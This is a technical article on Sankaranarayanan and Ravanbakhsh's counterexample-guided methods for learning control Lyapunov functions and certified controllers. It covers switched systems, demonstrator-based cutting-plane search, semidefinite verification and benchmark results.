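# Sriram Sankaranarayanan on learning Lyapunov functions and certified controllers from counterexamples

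## Control Lyapunov functions and the first counterexample-guided searches, 2015 to 2016

Sriram Sankaranarayanan is a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder. With Hadi Ravanbakhsh, whose doctorate he supervised there, he developed a method for computing controllers with a mathematical proof of stability or safety. Engineers usually design a controller first and verify it afterwards. If verification fails, they repair the faulty scenario, which may create another. In *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design*, Ravanbakhsh (2018) describes the alternative that the two pursued from 2015 on, which starts from the specification and builds the controller in a way that guarantees it is correct. The proof depends on a function of the system's state called a control Lyapunov function, and finding that function is most of the work.

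### Lyapunov functions and the choice of input

In control theory the *plant* is the system that a controller acts on, such as a pendulum on a cart, a vehicle or a heated building. Its state x is a list of n numbers (positions, speeds, temperatures). The controller supplies an input u from an allowed set U, and in the mathematical model of the plant the state then changes at the rate

dx/dt = f(x, u).

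A *feedback law* K assigns an input K(x) to every state x. Often its purpose is to bring the plant to a target state, by convention the origin, and keep it there. *Asymptotic stability*, the formal version of this goal, requires that every trajectory converge to the origin and that trajectories starting near the origin stay near it. The second condition means that for any radius ε there is a radius δ such that trajectories starting within δ of the origin never go further than ε from it. Without this condition, a pendulum released near its rest position could swing far away before settling there.

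Few nonlinear differential equations have solutions that anyone can write down, so a direct check of all trajectories is rarely possible. Aleksandr Lyapunov's way around this was to look for a function V of the state with three properties:

- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 for every x ≠ 0;
- ∇V(x)·f(x, K(x)) < 0 for every x ≠ 0.

The expression in the last line, the gradient of V times the velocity of the state, is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory. V therefore behaves like the height of a ball rolling down a bowl with a single lowest point. If V also grows without limit far from the origin, the conclusion holds for every starting state. On a bounded region, it holds for starting states inside a level set of V that fits within the region.

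A Lyapunov function certifies a feedback law that somebody already has. In the 1980s Zvi Artstein and Eduardo Sontag extended the idea to plants whose input is still open. A *control Lyapunov function* (CLF) is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, and for every x ≠ 0 there is some u in U with

∇V(x)·f(x, u) < 0.

Artstein proved that a CLF guarantees a stabilizing feedback law, but his theorem does not produce one. Sontag's formula does, for plants that are affine in the input, meaning that f(x, u) = f₀(x) + f₁(x)u₁ + … + fₘ(x)uₘ. Let a = ∇V·f₀, the rate at which V changes with no input, let bᵢ = ∇V·fᵢ, the influence of the i-th input on that rate, and let β be the sum of the bᵢ². The controller applies

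uᵢ = −bᵢ (a + √(a² + β²)) / β where β ≠ 0, and uᵢ = 0 where β = 0.

This works because substituting the formula for the inputs makes the rate of change of V equal to a + Σ bᵢuᵢ = −√(a² + β²), which is negative. Where β = 0, the inputs do not affect the rate of change of V, but the CLF condition ensures that a is already negative. The formula assumes inputs of unlimited size, and later authors adapted it to inputs confined to a ball or a polytope.

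An example from Ravanbakhsh's thesis has two state variables, with dx₁/dt = −x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁ + u. For V = x₁² + x₂² − x₁x₂, the quantities are a = x₂² − x₁² and b = 2x₂ − x₁. The input has no effect on dV/dt along the line x₁ = 2x₂, but a = −3x₂² there, so V still falls and is a valid CLF. At the state (0, 1), the formula gives u ≈ −2.56, and V falls at the rate √17 ≈ 4.12. The thesis misprints the cross term with a plus sign, and with that sign V is not a CLF. The input then has no effect on dV/dt along x₁ = −2x₂, where V grows at the rate 3x₂² under any controller.

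### Why the search is hard

The usual way to look for a CLF is to fix a *template*, a weighted sum V(x) = c₁g₁(x) + … + cᵣgᵣ(x) of chosen terms, such as all products of two state variables, and search for the weights c. This means deciding whether there exist weights such that for all states there exists an input that makes V decrease. General procedures for removing such nested quantifiers from nonlinear formulas require too much computation to be practical. The value function of a suitably chosen optimal control problem is also a CLF, but computing it means solving the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman partial differential equation, which is itself hard.

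Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, also discuss searching for V and the feedback law together. In the two-variable example, suppose V = c₁x₁² + c₂x₂² + c₃x₁x₂ and u = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂. The input enters the rate of change of V through the product (2c₂x₂ + c₃x₁)(k₁x₁ + k₂x₂), which contains terms such as c₂k₁. This removes the innermost "there exists" but makes the constraints bilinear. They are linear in c for fixed k and in k for fixed c, but not convex in the two together. Prieur and colleagues showed that the solution set of such a problem can be disconnected. A common approach alternates between improving c with k fixed and improving k with c fixed, but it can get stuck at a point where neither step helps, even though a solution exists elsewhere. The joint search also finds only feedback laws of the assumed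 form, whereas a CLF leaves the form of the law open.

### The counterexample loop

Sankaranarayanan and Ravanbakhsh took their search procedure from programming. Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues had devised *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS) to complete "sketches", programs with a few missing constants, so that they behave correctly on all inputs. CEGIS finds constants that work on a short list of example inputs, then checks them on every input. If the check fails, it produces an input on which the program behaves incorrectly. CEGIS adds that input to the list and repeats the cycle. Kapinski, Deshmukh, Sankaranarayanan and Aréchiga had already used a similar loop in 2014 to find ordinary Lyapunov functions, for systems with no control input left to choose.

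Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan moved to CLFs in 2015, beginning with *Counterexample-guided stabilization of switched systems using control lyapunov functions* (2015), a two-page contribution to the hybrid-systems conference HSCC in Seattle that April. The plants were switched systems, in which the controller has no continuous input and selects one of finitely many modes, each with its own differential equation. Because there are finitely many modes, "there exists an input" becomes "mode 1 works, or mode 2 works, or …". This removes a quantifier and leaves the pattern "there exist weights such that for all states", which CEGIS handles. Affine plants with inputs in a polytope can be treated the same way. At a fixed state, the rate of change of V is linear in the input u, so its minimum lies at a corner of the polytope, and each corner can serve as a mode.

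Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Counter-Example Guided Synthesis of Control Lyapunov Functions for Switched Systems*, presented at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control (CDC) in 2015, run the loop as follows:

1. The user supplies the modes, a box of states around the origin and a template, by default all monomials of degree two. The corners of the box are the initial examples.
2. The *learner*, the constraint solver Z3, finds weights for which V is positive and some mode makes it decrease at every example so far. If there are none, the search has failed.
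3. The *verifier* holds these weights fixed and looks for a violation anywhere in the box. If it proves that there is none, V is a CLF and the search ends.
4. Otherwise the violation is a *counterexample*. It joins the examples, and the loop returns to the learner, which can never propose the same weights again.

*Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Switched Controllers for Reach-While-Stay Properties*, Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan's longer account of May 2015, used a different verifier, dReal, which solves nonlinear formulas over the real numbers. dReal either proves that no violation exists or returns a point that violates a slightly perturbed version of the condition. It can therefore reject a good candidate because of a spurious counterexample, but it does not accept a bad one. dReal is also slow, and the CDC version replaced it with a semidefinite relaxation, a convex approximation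 of the polynomial problem. Like dReal, the relaxation can prove a candidate valid but may fail to recognize a valid one.

The learner's task looks easier than it is. V is linear in its weights, so at any one example each requirement is a linear inequality. Consider the oscillator dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x + u with u = 1 or u = −1, one of the benchmarks, and the template c₁x² + c₂xy + c₃y². At the example (1, 1), leaving safety margins aside, V decreases if

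2c₁ + c₂ < 0 (with u = 1) or 2c₁ − c₂ − 4c₃ < 0 (with u = −1).

Either inequality alone restricts the weights to one side of a plane, which is a convex region. The "or" allows the union of two such regions, which is not convex, and every further counterexample adds another "or". With two modes and 50 counterexamples, there are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) ways to assign a mode to each counterexample. Each assignment gives an easy linear problem, but deciding whether any of them has a solution is NP-hard. Z3 prunes most combinations without trying them, but it isn't guaranteed to do so. The demonstrator that Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan added in 2017 removes the "or" by specifying one input at each counterexample.

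The plain loop may never stop, because the rejected weights can approach a limit indefinitely. The May 2015 paper ensures that it stops by requiring a small fixed margin at each counterexample. Each rejection then eliminates a ball of weights of fixed radius, and only finitely many such balls fit into the bounded region of weights, though their number can grow exponentially with the number of weights. The first implementation collected far too many nearly identical counterexamples and failed on most of the benchmarks. It became usable once dReal searched for large violations first, and for slight ones only if it found no large ones.

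### Keeping the switches apart

A CLF for a switched system is not enough to give a usable controller, because the controller might switch modes infinitely often in a finite time. In an example from Ravanbakhsh's thesis, the state moves with velocity (−1, −2) in one mode and (−1, 2) in the other, and the controller switches whenever the state meets the line x₂ = −x₁ or x₂ = x₁. Starting from (1, 0), the first stretch lasts 1/3 of a time unit and the second 4/9, and each later stretch is a third as long as the one before. Infinitely many switches therefore occur before time 1, and the model does not define what happens after that. This is called Zeno behaviour, after Zeno of Elea. Besides being a problem for the hardware, it invalidates the stability argument, because V can decrease at every moment while the trajectory converges to a state that is not the target.

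The remedy is to leave a gap between the condition for entering a mode and the condition for leaving it. Choose a margin ε > 0 and a constant λ > 1. The controller enters a mode only if V falls faster than ε per unit of time there, and leaves it only when the rate of fall has slackened to ε/λ. On a bounded region the second derivative of V along the mode's trajectories has some upper bound Λ, so the slackening takes at least

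δ = (λ − 1)ε / (λΛ).

This δ is a *minimum dwell time*, and a digital controller that re-evaluates its choice every δ time units keeps the guarantee. For an inverted pendulum whose only inputs are forces of −30 and 30, Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan found a quadratic CLF and a dwell time of only 0.0002 seconds. This is a worst-case lower bound, so a real run may switch much less often.

A constant margin cannot hold all the way to the origin, since V flattens out there and its rate of change tends to zero. For true asymptotic stability the CDC paper therefore uses a margin εφ(x) that shrinks with the state, such as φ(x) = x₁² + … + xₙ², and requires that on any bounded region the second derivative of V and the rate of change of φ stay below fixed multiples Λ₁φ and Λ₂φ. During a stay of length δ in one mode φ grows at most by the factor e^(Λ₂δ), and comparing the rates of fall at the start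 and end of the stay gives

ε(1 − e^(Λ₂δ)/λ) ≤ Λ₁ e^(Λ₂δ) δ.

As δ shrinks to zero, the right side vanishes while the left side approaches the positive value ε(1 − 1/λ), so δ cannot be arbitrarily small. Because the value of φ at the moment of switching has cancelled out, the bound is the same however close the state is to the origin. Whether a given φ qualifies depends only on which monomials occur in the template and the plant, so the user can check this before searching for weights. The construction needs a mode in which the plant can rest at the origin. Many switched plants have no such mode, and for those the target was a small neighbourhood of the origin instead.

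### Reaching a target without leaving the safe set

That weaker goal is a case of *reach-while-stay*: from any state in an initial set I, the system must reach a goal set G without first leaving a safe set S. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2015), in *A Counter-Example Guided Framework for Robust Synthesis of Switched Systems*, state the certificate in its most compact form. With G inside I, and I in the interior of S, it is a smooth function C such that

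- C(x) < 0 for every x in I;
- C(x) > 0 for every x on the boundary of S;
- for every x in S but outside G, some mode makes C fall faster than ε per unit of time.

These conditions guarantee that a trajectory starting in I reaches G without first leaving S. C is negative in I and positive on the boundary of S, so C would have to rise to zero before the trajectory could leave S. But the switching rule makes C fall at a rate of at least ε/λ while the state is in S and outside G, so the trajectory cannot escape. It also cannot stay in S forever without entering G. C is continuous on a closed and bounded set, so it has a smallest value there, say −M, and the state must enter G within time λM/ε. This argument requires the dwell time, because without it infinitely many switches might occur before that time is reached.

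Disturbances such as a gust of wind change only the requirement that C fall. If d stands for the disturbance and D for the set of its possible values, then for every x in S outside G there must be a mode that makes C fall faster than ε for all d in D. The same mode must work for every d because the controller picks it without knowing the disturbance. To refute a candidate, the verifier must show that every mode fails, and different disturbances may rule out different modes. A counterexample therefore consists of a state and one disturbance per mode, which takes 15 numbers for a plant with three variables and four modes, and 45 for one with nine variables and the same number of modes. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan's *Robust Controller Synthesis of Switched Systems Using Counterexample Guided Framework* (2016), which appeared at the embedded-software conference EMSOFT, also treats the disturbed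 case.

A 2017 follow-up by the same authors, *A Class of Control Certificates to Ensure Reach-While-Stay for Switched Systems*, observes that a single simple polynomial that serves as both a barrier function and a Lyapunov function is often hard to find. It uses two separate functions instead, with a compatibility condition between them.

### Benchmarks

The May 2015 paper applied the dReal version to 20 problems from the literature with two to nine state variables. The text reports 18 successes, but three runs in the results table passed the one-hour limit, which leaves 17. The verifier took nearly all the time, including 2,994 of 2,996 seconds on the largest problem solved, which had six variables. Only eight of the problems allowed a comparison with other tools, which divide the state space into cells and solve the resulting finite problem. On one problem with two variables, the tool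 PESSOA took 6,881 seconds and the loop took 50, while CoSyMA was slightly faster than the loop on two small problems. Those tools also handle a much wider range of specifications, so the comparison favours the more specialised loop.

For the CDC paper, Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan ran the relaxation on 14 switched systems. It solved 13, while the dReal version had solved 11. It solved problems with three, four and nine variables on which dReal had timed out, and cut the time on another three-variable problem from 355 seconds to 1.3. It failed only on a two-variable problem that dReal had solved in under four seconds, so the relaxation does lose valid certificates in practice.

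A family of heating problems shows how the two verifiers scale. In each problem, a few heaters must keep several rooms near a set temperature. The times come from the robust-synthesis paper, which used a one-hour limit and small disturbances.

| Rooms (state variables) | Modes | dReal | Relaxation | dReal, with disturbance | Relaxation, with disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2.2 s | 0.5 s | 14.5 s | 7.7 s |
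| 4 | 5 | 14.9 s | 1.5 s | timed out | 64.6 s |
| 5 | 6 | 596.5 s | 3.7 s | timed out | 484.8 s |
| 6 | 4 | 2,995.6 s | 9.2 s | timed out | 679.0 s |
| 9 | 4 | timed out | 202.3 s | timed out | failed |

Numerical errors in the convex solver caused the failure in the last row. With a disturbance one fiftieth the size, the search succeeded in just under six hours. The loop needed only one or two candidates for each undisturbed problem, so these problems test the verifier far more than the learner.

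The seven affine plants in the CDC paper were harder for the learner. The relaxation version solved the four with two variables in at most 6.2 seconds each and the one with three variables in 3 seconds. The quadratic template failed on a plant with four variables. With nine monomials picked by hand to suit that plant's equations, the loop found a CLF after 46 iterations and 202 seconds, of which Z3 took 164 and the convex solver 30. On the remaining plant, with six variables, the search timed out because Z3 could no longer find candidates. Now that the verifier was faster, the disjunctions in the candidate search had become the bottleneck.

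## Adding a demonstrator: how the method of 2017 to 2019 works

The disjunctions arise because a counterexample identifies a state where a candidate fails but not which input should make V decrease there, so the learner has to allow for every input. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan took the missing input from an existing controller, which they called the *demonstrator*. They presented this method in *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2017, and published an extended version in the journal Autonomous Robots in February 2019.

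A demonstrator is any function D that returns an allowed input for each state. The method treats it as a black box and does not assume that it is correct. In the experiments it was a *model predictive controller* (MPC), a program that simulates the plant some way ahead, numerically optimizes a sequence of inputs, applies the first one and then starts again. For a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating arm, the MPC looked 30 time steps ahead and minimized the sum of the squared states and inputs, with extra weight on the final state. The optimization may find only a local minimum, and Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan tested their MPC in hundreds of simulations but had no proof that it worked. They ran it offline, at the counterexamples. The finished controller computes its inputs from V, without running the MPC.

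### Propose, verify, query, cut

At a counterexample xⱼ the demonstrator returns an input uⱼ = D(xⱼ). From then on, the learner accepts only weights for which

V(xⱼ) > 0 and ∇V(xⱼ)·f(xⱼ, uⱼ) < 0.

Both conditions are linear in the weights, so fifty counterexamples give at most 100 inequalities that must all hold, instead of up to 2⁵⁰ combinations. The weights that satisfy them all form a convex polytope. Linear programming either finds a point in it, which becomes the next proposal, or shows that it is empty, and the search fails.

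The verifier then checks the proposal as before, at every state and with every allowed input, without using the demonstrator. If it finds a counterexample, the demonstrator supplies one input for that state, and the two new inequalities shrink the polytope further.

The cut always excludes the candidate that has just failed, even if the demonstrator returns nonsense. At a counterexample, either V is not positive or no allowed input, including the demonstrator's, makes V decrease. If V is not positive, the inequality V(xⱼ) > 0 is enough to exclude the candidate, so the journal version's implementation skips the query and avoids a computationally demanding call to the MPC.

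### A worked example

Take a plant with position x₁ and velocity x₂ whose input is the acceleration:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u,

with u unbounded. Let the template be V = c₁x₁² + c₂x₁x₂ + c₃x₂² and the demonstrator u = −x₁ − x₂. The rate of change of V is

dV/dt = (2c₁x₁ + c₂x₂)x₂ + (c₂x₁ + 2c₃x₂)u.

Suppose the learner proposes the weights (1, 0, 1), so that V = x₁² + x₂². At the state (1, 0), dV/dt = 0 for every u, so the candidate fails. For general weights, the rate at (1, 0) is c₂u, which without a demonstrator would give only the constraint that c₂ > 0 or c₂ < 0. The demonstrator returns u = −1, which makes the rate −c₂. The cut is therefore c₁ > 0 (from V > 0) and c₂ > 0 (from dV/dt < 0).

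If the learner now proposes (1, 1, 1), the candidate V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² passes. V is positive away from the origin. The input affects dV/dt everywhere except on the line x₁ = −2x₂, where dV/dt = −3x₂², which is negative away from the origin. Under the demonstrator's law, dV/dt = −V, so V decays as e^(−t).

In this example the demonstrator picked the only useful side of the "or". A little algebra shows that the CLFs in this template are exactly the functions with c₁ > 0, c₂ > 0 and 4c₁c₃ > c₂², so no choice of weights with c₂ < 0 would have worked. A learner without a demonstrator would have needed further counterexamples to find that out.

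The cuts can also remove valid functions. By the same test, 3x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² is a CLF. At (1, 1) its rate of change is 7 + 3u, so u = −3 makes it fall, but the demonstrator's input of −2 makes it rise. If another candidate fails at (1, 1), the resulting cut removes this function too. The only functions that no cut can remove are those *compatible with the demonstrator*, which are positive and decrease under the demonstrator's input at every state except the origin. Such a function is an ordinary Lyapunov function for the plant under the demonstrator's control.

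### Why the search stops

Each cut excludes the last candidate, but infinitely many others may remain. If the candidate was near a corner of the polytope, the cut may remove only a sliver, whereas any cut through a central point removes a substantial part. *Cutting-plane methods* in convex optimization are based on this idea and differ in how they define the centre.

Choosing the centre of gravity guarantees that each cut leaves at most about 63% of the polytope's volume, but that centre takes a great deal of computation to find. The Chebyshev centre, the middle of the largest ball that fits inside, takes only a linear program to find but guarantees no fixed reduction in volume. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan chose the centre of the largest ellipsoid inside the polytope, which a convex solver can find. Boyd, in lecture slides for a Stanford optimization course, recommends this method when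 each cut takes a lot of work to obtain. Here each cut requires a verification and often a run of the MPC.

After a cut through or beyond this centre, the largest ellipsoid that fits in the remaining region has at most 8/9 of the previous one's volume, whatever the number of weights. Tarasov, Khachiyan and Erlikh proved this in 1988, and Khachiyan improved the factor to about 0.844 in *An Inequality for the Volume of Inscribed Ellipsoids* (1990). His proof combines the old and new ellipsoids into a third that also fits inside the original polytope. The new ellipsoid lies on one side of the cut, so the old centre cannot be in its interior, and this offset between the old and new ellipsoids increases the third one's volume. The third cannot be larger than the old ellipsoid, which is the largest that fits, and this limits the new one's volume.

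The bound on the number of steps needs three quantities:

- r is the number of weights in the template.
- Δ is the size of the initial search region, in which every weight lies between −Δ and Δ.
- δ is the radius of the smallest ball of compatible weights that the search must not miss.

The largest ellipsoid in the initial box is a ball of radius Δ, with volume γΔʳ, where γ is the volume of the unit ball in r dimensions. Once the largest ellipsoid has a volume below γδʳ, no ball of radius δ fits in the polytope, and the search reports failure. After k cuts the volume is at most (8/9)ᵏγΔʳ, so the search takes at most

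r · ln(Δ/δ) / ln(9/8)

steps, rounded up. The journal version used Δ = 100 and δ = 0.001. A quadratic template for a plant with four state variables has r = 10, which gives a bound of 978 steps. Khachiyan's factor would lower it to about 680.

The 2017 paper had a weaker bound, based on the volume of the polytope itself. That volume shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − 1/r per cut, which gives a bound of order r² steps. For r = 10, the older bound is 1,093 steps and the newer one 978. For a quadratic template with eight state variables, where r = 36, they are about 14,700 and 3,500. The older stopping rule was also hard to apply, because computing the volume of a polytope is #P-hard (as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula), while the volume of an ellipsoid is easy to compute.

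In the worked example, with Δ = 100, the centre rule can produce this sequence:

| Candidate (c₁, c₂, c₃) | Counterexample | What fails there | New inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | V is not positive | c₁ > 0 |
| (50, 0, 0) | (0, 1) | V is not positive | c₃ > 0 |
| (50, 0, 50) | (1, 0) | no input makes V decrease | c₂ > 0 |
| (50, 50, 50) | none | nothing | none |

The polytope is a box throughout, and each cut halves it, so the ellipsoid shrinks much faster than the bound requires. Only the third candidate leads to a query. The last two are the earlier candidates multiplied by 50. Multiplying V by a positive number does not affect whether it is a CLF, so only the ratio Δ/δ matters in the bound.

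Sankaranarayanan used this kind of argument again in later work. In *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples*, Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2022) found that their basic loop for piecewise linear functions could run forever, and they used a cutting-plane argument to ensure that it stops. *Synthesizing Min-Max Control Barrier Functions For Switched Affine Systems* (2025) uses the same ellipsoid centre to search for functions that certify safety.

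### How the verifier checks a candidate

To reject a candidate, the verifier needs a state x ≠ 0 where V(x) ≤ 0, or one where V fails to decrease under every allowed input. The second condition is harder to test because of the words "every allowed input". As in Sontag's formula, let a be the rate of change of V with no input and bᵢ the influence of the i-th input on that rate. Write the polytope of allowed inputs as Pu ≥ q, with one row for each face. The verifier must then find a state where

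a + b₁u₁ + … + bₘuₘ ≥ 0 for every u with Pu ≥ q.

*Farkas' lemma*, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, removes the "for every". The condition holds exactly when there are multipliers λ ≥ 0, one per face, such that

Pᵀλ = (b₁, …, bₘ) and λᵀq ≥ −a.

One direction is easy to check, because given such multipliers, the rate of change is a + λᵀPu ≥ a + λᵀq ≥ 0 for any allowed u. For a single input between −1 and 1, the conditions become λ₁ − λ₂ = b and λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ a, which have a solution exactly when |b| ≤ a. In that case even the best input, which lowers the rate by |b|, cannot make it negative. The lemma also avoids listing the corners of the input polytope, which helps because a box of m inputs has 2ᵐ corners but only 2m faces.

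The verifier must still decide whether some x and λ satisfy a set of polynomial conditions. This is NP-hard in general, so it uses a semidefinite relaxation. It forms the vector **m** of all monomials in the entries of x and λ up to some degree D, and then the matrix Z = **mm**ᵀ. Every polynomial in these entries of degree up to 2D is a linear function of Z. With a single variable x and D = 1, the rows of Z are (1, x) and (x, x²).

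A matrix that comes from a state has a 1 in its top left corner, is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues) and has rank one. The relaxation drops the rank condition because it is not convex. With one variable, the relaxation allows any matrix with rows (1, s) and (s, t) where t ≥ s², although only those with t = s² come from a state. The solver then maximizes the sum of the diagonal entries over all matrices that satisfy the conditions for a violation. This sum is 1 for the matrix of the origin and larger for every other matrix. If the maximum is 1, there is no violation away from the origin, and V is a CLF. A larger maximum may come from a real violation or from one of the extra matrices, so the relaxation sometimes rejects a valid candidate.

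The journal version misstates one constraint here by requiring Z minus the matrix of the origin to be positive semidefinite, which rules out every state except the origin. The argument works if Z itself is positive semidefinite with a 1 in the corner.

A larger D makes the relaxation more precise, but solving it takes more computation. For four state variables and one bounded input, which adds two multipliers, Z has 84 rows at D = 3 and 210 at D = 4.

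If a candidate fails, the solver returns a matrix Z that may not correspond to any state. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) would require x = 0 and x² = 1. Taking only the entry for x gives the origin, where V need not decrease. A cut based on that state might not exclude the candidate, and the learner could propose it again. The learner therefore keeps the whole matrix and evaluates the template's terms on its entries, which leaves the inequalities linear in the weights. The demonstrator does need a state, so it receives the projection π(Z), the entries of Z in the positions of x₁, …, xₙ. By Farkas' lemma again, no allowed input makes V decrease at Z in the relaxed sense. The cut therefore excludes the candidate whatever input the demonstrator returns for π(Z), and the bound on the number of steps still holds.

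The verifier can also look for the counterexample with the largest violation, so that the cut lies further from the failed candidate and removes more candidates. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan did not prove a better bound for this variant.

### What success and failure mean

If the search succeeds, the proof that V is a CLF comes from the verifier alone. Suppose the demonstrator in the worked example is u = −x₁, which has no damping and makes the plant oscillate forever. No function is compatible with this demonstrator, because none can keep decreasing along a trajectory that returns to its starting point. But at (1, 0) it returns −1, as the good demonstrator does, so the search in the table is unchanged and still ends with a valid CLF.

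Both versions of the paper state that the search fails "if and only if" the template contains no CLF compatible with the demonstrator. The undamped demonstrator shows that this claim is too strong. The proofs in both versions establish only that if no weights remain, the template contains no compatible CLF.

A bad demonstrator can make the search miss a solution, but it cannot make an invalid function pass. If the demonstrator's signs are reversed to u = x₁ + x₂, it returns +1 at (1, 0), and the cut becomes c₂ < 0, which removes every CLF in the template. The verifier then rejects every later candidate, and the search reports failure after at most 294 steps.

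Failure under the ellipsoid rule shows only that the template contains no function that is *robustly compatible* with the demonstrator, meaning that all weights within distance δ of the function's own also give compatible functions. There may still be a CLF with other terms, one that needs different inputs from the demonstrator's, or a compatible one that a weight change within δ could make incompatible. The 2017 paper defined robustness without reference to the demonstrator, as a ball of weights that all give CLFs. That definition does not support the conclusion, because a cut can remove a whole ball of CLFs around a function such as 3x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂². The journal version changed the definition.

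With the semidefinite relaxation, failure rules out even less. A function must also satisfy the conditions at matrices that correspond to no state, using the input that the demonstrator returns for the state obtained by projecting the matrix. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan call this combination of projection and demonstrator the *relaxed demonstrator*. A function may be compatible with the original demonstrator at every state and still be eliminated by a cut from one of the extra matrices. Failure therefore excludes only functions that are robustly compatible with the relaxed demonstrator.

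If the demonstrator is smooth and brings the plant to the origin at an exponential rate on a bounded region, a theorem guarantees that some polynomial is compatible with it there. The theorem does not limit the polynomial's degree or ensure that the relaxation can verify its compatibility. After a failure, the user can enlarge the template, raise D or retune the demonstrator. The demonstrator could be a human operator, but people may handle nearly identical states in different ways, and then no single function may be compatible with all their choices. The method does not handle noisy or erroneous demonstrations of this kind.

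### Targets, safe sets and planned trajectories

The loop needs few changes for reach-while-stay. The location of a counterexample determines which of the certificate's three conditions it adds as an inequality. Where V has to decrease, it must decrease under the demonstrator's input. The inequalities are still linear in the weights.

Some plants need a function that also depends on time. No continuous feedback law can stabilize a unicycle at a fixed position, so it has no continuous CLF, but a controller can still keep it close to a planned trajectory. For a manoeuvre that lasts from time 0 to time T, the learner looks for a function V(x, t) such that

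- V(x, 0) < 0 for every x in the initial set;
- V(x, T) > 0 for every x outside the interior of the target;
- V(x, t) > 0 at all times for every x outside the interior of the safe set;
- at every time and every state in the safe set, some input makes ∂V/∂t + ∇V·f(x, u) negative.

As in the time-independent case, V starts negative and keeps falling, so the state cannot leave the safe set. At time T, V is still negative, so the state must be in the target. The states where V is negative form a tube, called a *funnel*, around the planned trajectory. A longer route can be divided into segments, each with its own funnel, provided that each funnel ends inside the initial set of the next.

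## What the experiments found and what the proofs cover

In the Autonomous Robots paper, Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan ran the method on a laptop for eight control problems with three to eight state variables. All their templates were quadratic in the state. For each plant, they used a hand-tuned model predictive controller as the demonstrator, adjusting its cost function whenever simulations did not meet the specification.

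### The cart with a rotating arm

The cart on a spring is a standard test problem called TORA (translational oscillations with a rotational actuator). Nothing damps the cart's motion, and the controller can influence it only by swinging a weighted arm inside it. In suitable coordinates the model is

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + ε sin x₃, dx₃/dt = x₄, dx₄/dt = u,

where x₃ is the arm's angle, ε is a constant and u lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The search covered a box in which x₁, x₂ and x₄ lie between −1 and 1, and x₃ between −2 and 2. The MPC used a time step of 1.

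With relaxation degree D = 3, the search failed after 118 iterations, 52 demonstrations and 14 minutes. With D = 4 and the same template and demonstrator, it succeeded after 76 iterations, 19 demonstrations and 8 minutes. The first failure therefore came from the relaxation, since the template did contain a CLF. Most of the counterexamples in the second run were states where V was not positive, which need no demonstration. The result was

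V = 1.60x₁² + 0.07x₁x₂ − 0.66x₁x₃ − 1.85x₁x₄ + 1.22x₂² + 0.31x₂x₃ − 0.28x₂x₄ + 0.44x₃² + 0.80x₃x₄ + 1.69x₄².

The goal stated in the paper's introduction is to keep every trajectory that starts in the box inside it, which no controller can achieve. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ > 0, the state leaves the box at once, whatever the arm does. A later theorem correctly limits the claim to the largest level set of V that fits inside the box. For the printed coefficients, that is roughly the region V < 1, which is a little under a fifth of the box's volume.

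### Results on all eight problems

The table lists the fastest successful run for each problem, then the results of two rival methods. The ducted fan is a small thrust-vectored aircraft from Caltech, and the double bicycle combines two bicycle models into one plant with eight state variables and four inputs.

| Problem | State variables | Iterations | Demonstrations | Minutes (in verifier) | Random demonstrations, success rate | Alternating optimization |
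|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, segment 1 | 3 | 71 | 23 | 12 (11) | 45% | failed |
| Unicycle, segment 2 | 3 | 57 | 2 | 4 (4) | 60% | failed |
| TORA | 4 | 76 | 19 | 8 (5) | 60% | succeeded |
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 50 | 34 | 19 (7) | 30% | succeeded |
| Bicycle | 4 | 25 | 7 | 1 (1) | 100% | succeeded |
| Ducted fan, forward flight | 4 | 64 | 4 | 10 (10) | 0% | numerical errors |
| Ducted fan, hovering | 6 | 124 | 57 | 47 (21) | 0% | failed |
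| Double bicycle | 8 | 81 | 30 | 46 (43) | 0% | numerical errors |

The searches took far fewer steps than the theoretical bounds of 978 for TORA and about 3,500 for the double bicycle. Early success explains only part of the difference, because the failed runs were short too. The failed TORA run exhausted the search region in 118 cuts, so each cut left on average at most about 38% of the ellipsoid's volume, while the bound assumes 89%.

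All eight searches failed at a lower relaxation degree before they succeeded at a higher one. A user whose search fails therefore cannot tell whether the template, the demonstrator or the relaxation caused the failure. On the double bicycle, the verifier already took 43 of the 46 minutes, so there is little scope for raising the degree.

The two unicycle problems are parts of one manoeuvre, in which the unicycle starts near (−1, −1) and must reach the neighbourhood of (2, 0) by way of the origin. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan planned a route in two segments and searched for a time-varying funnel around each. The search took 23 demonstrations for the first segment, which is curved, and two for the second, which is straight. The first funnel ends, and the second begins, in the ball of radius 1 around the origin. That is a loose tolerance for a route three units wide, although the radius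 is measured in transformed coordinates, not as distance on the ground.

### Comparisons with other methods

The 2015 loop, which uses counterexamples but no demonstrator, solved none of the eight problems within two hours. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan concluded that demonstrations are essential for fast convergence.

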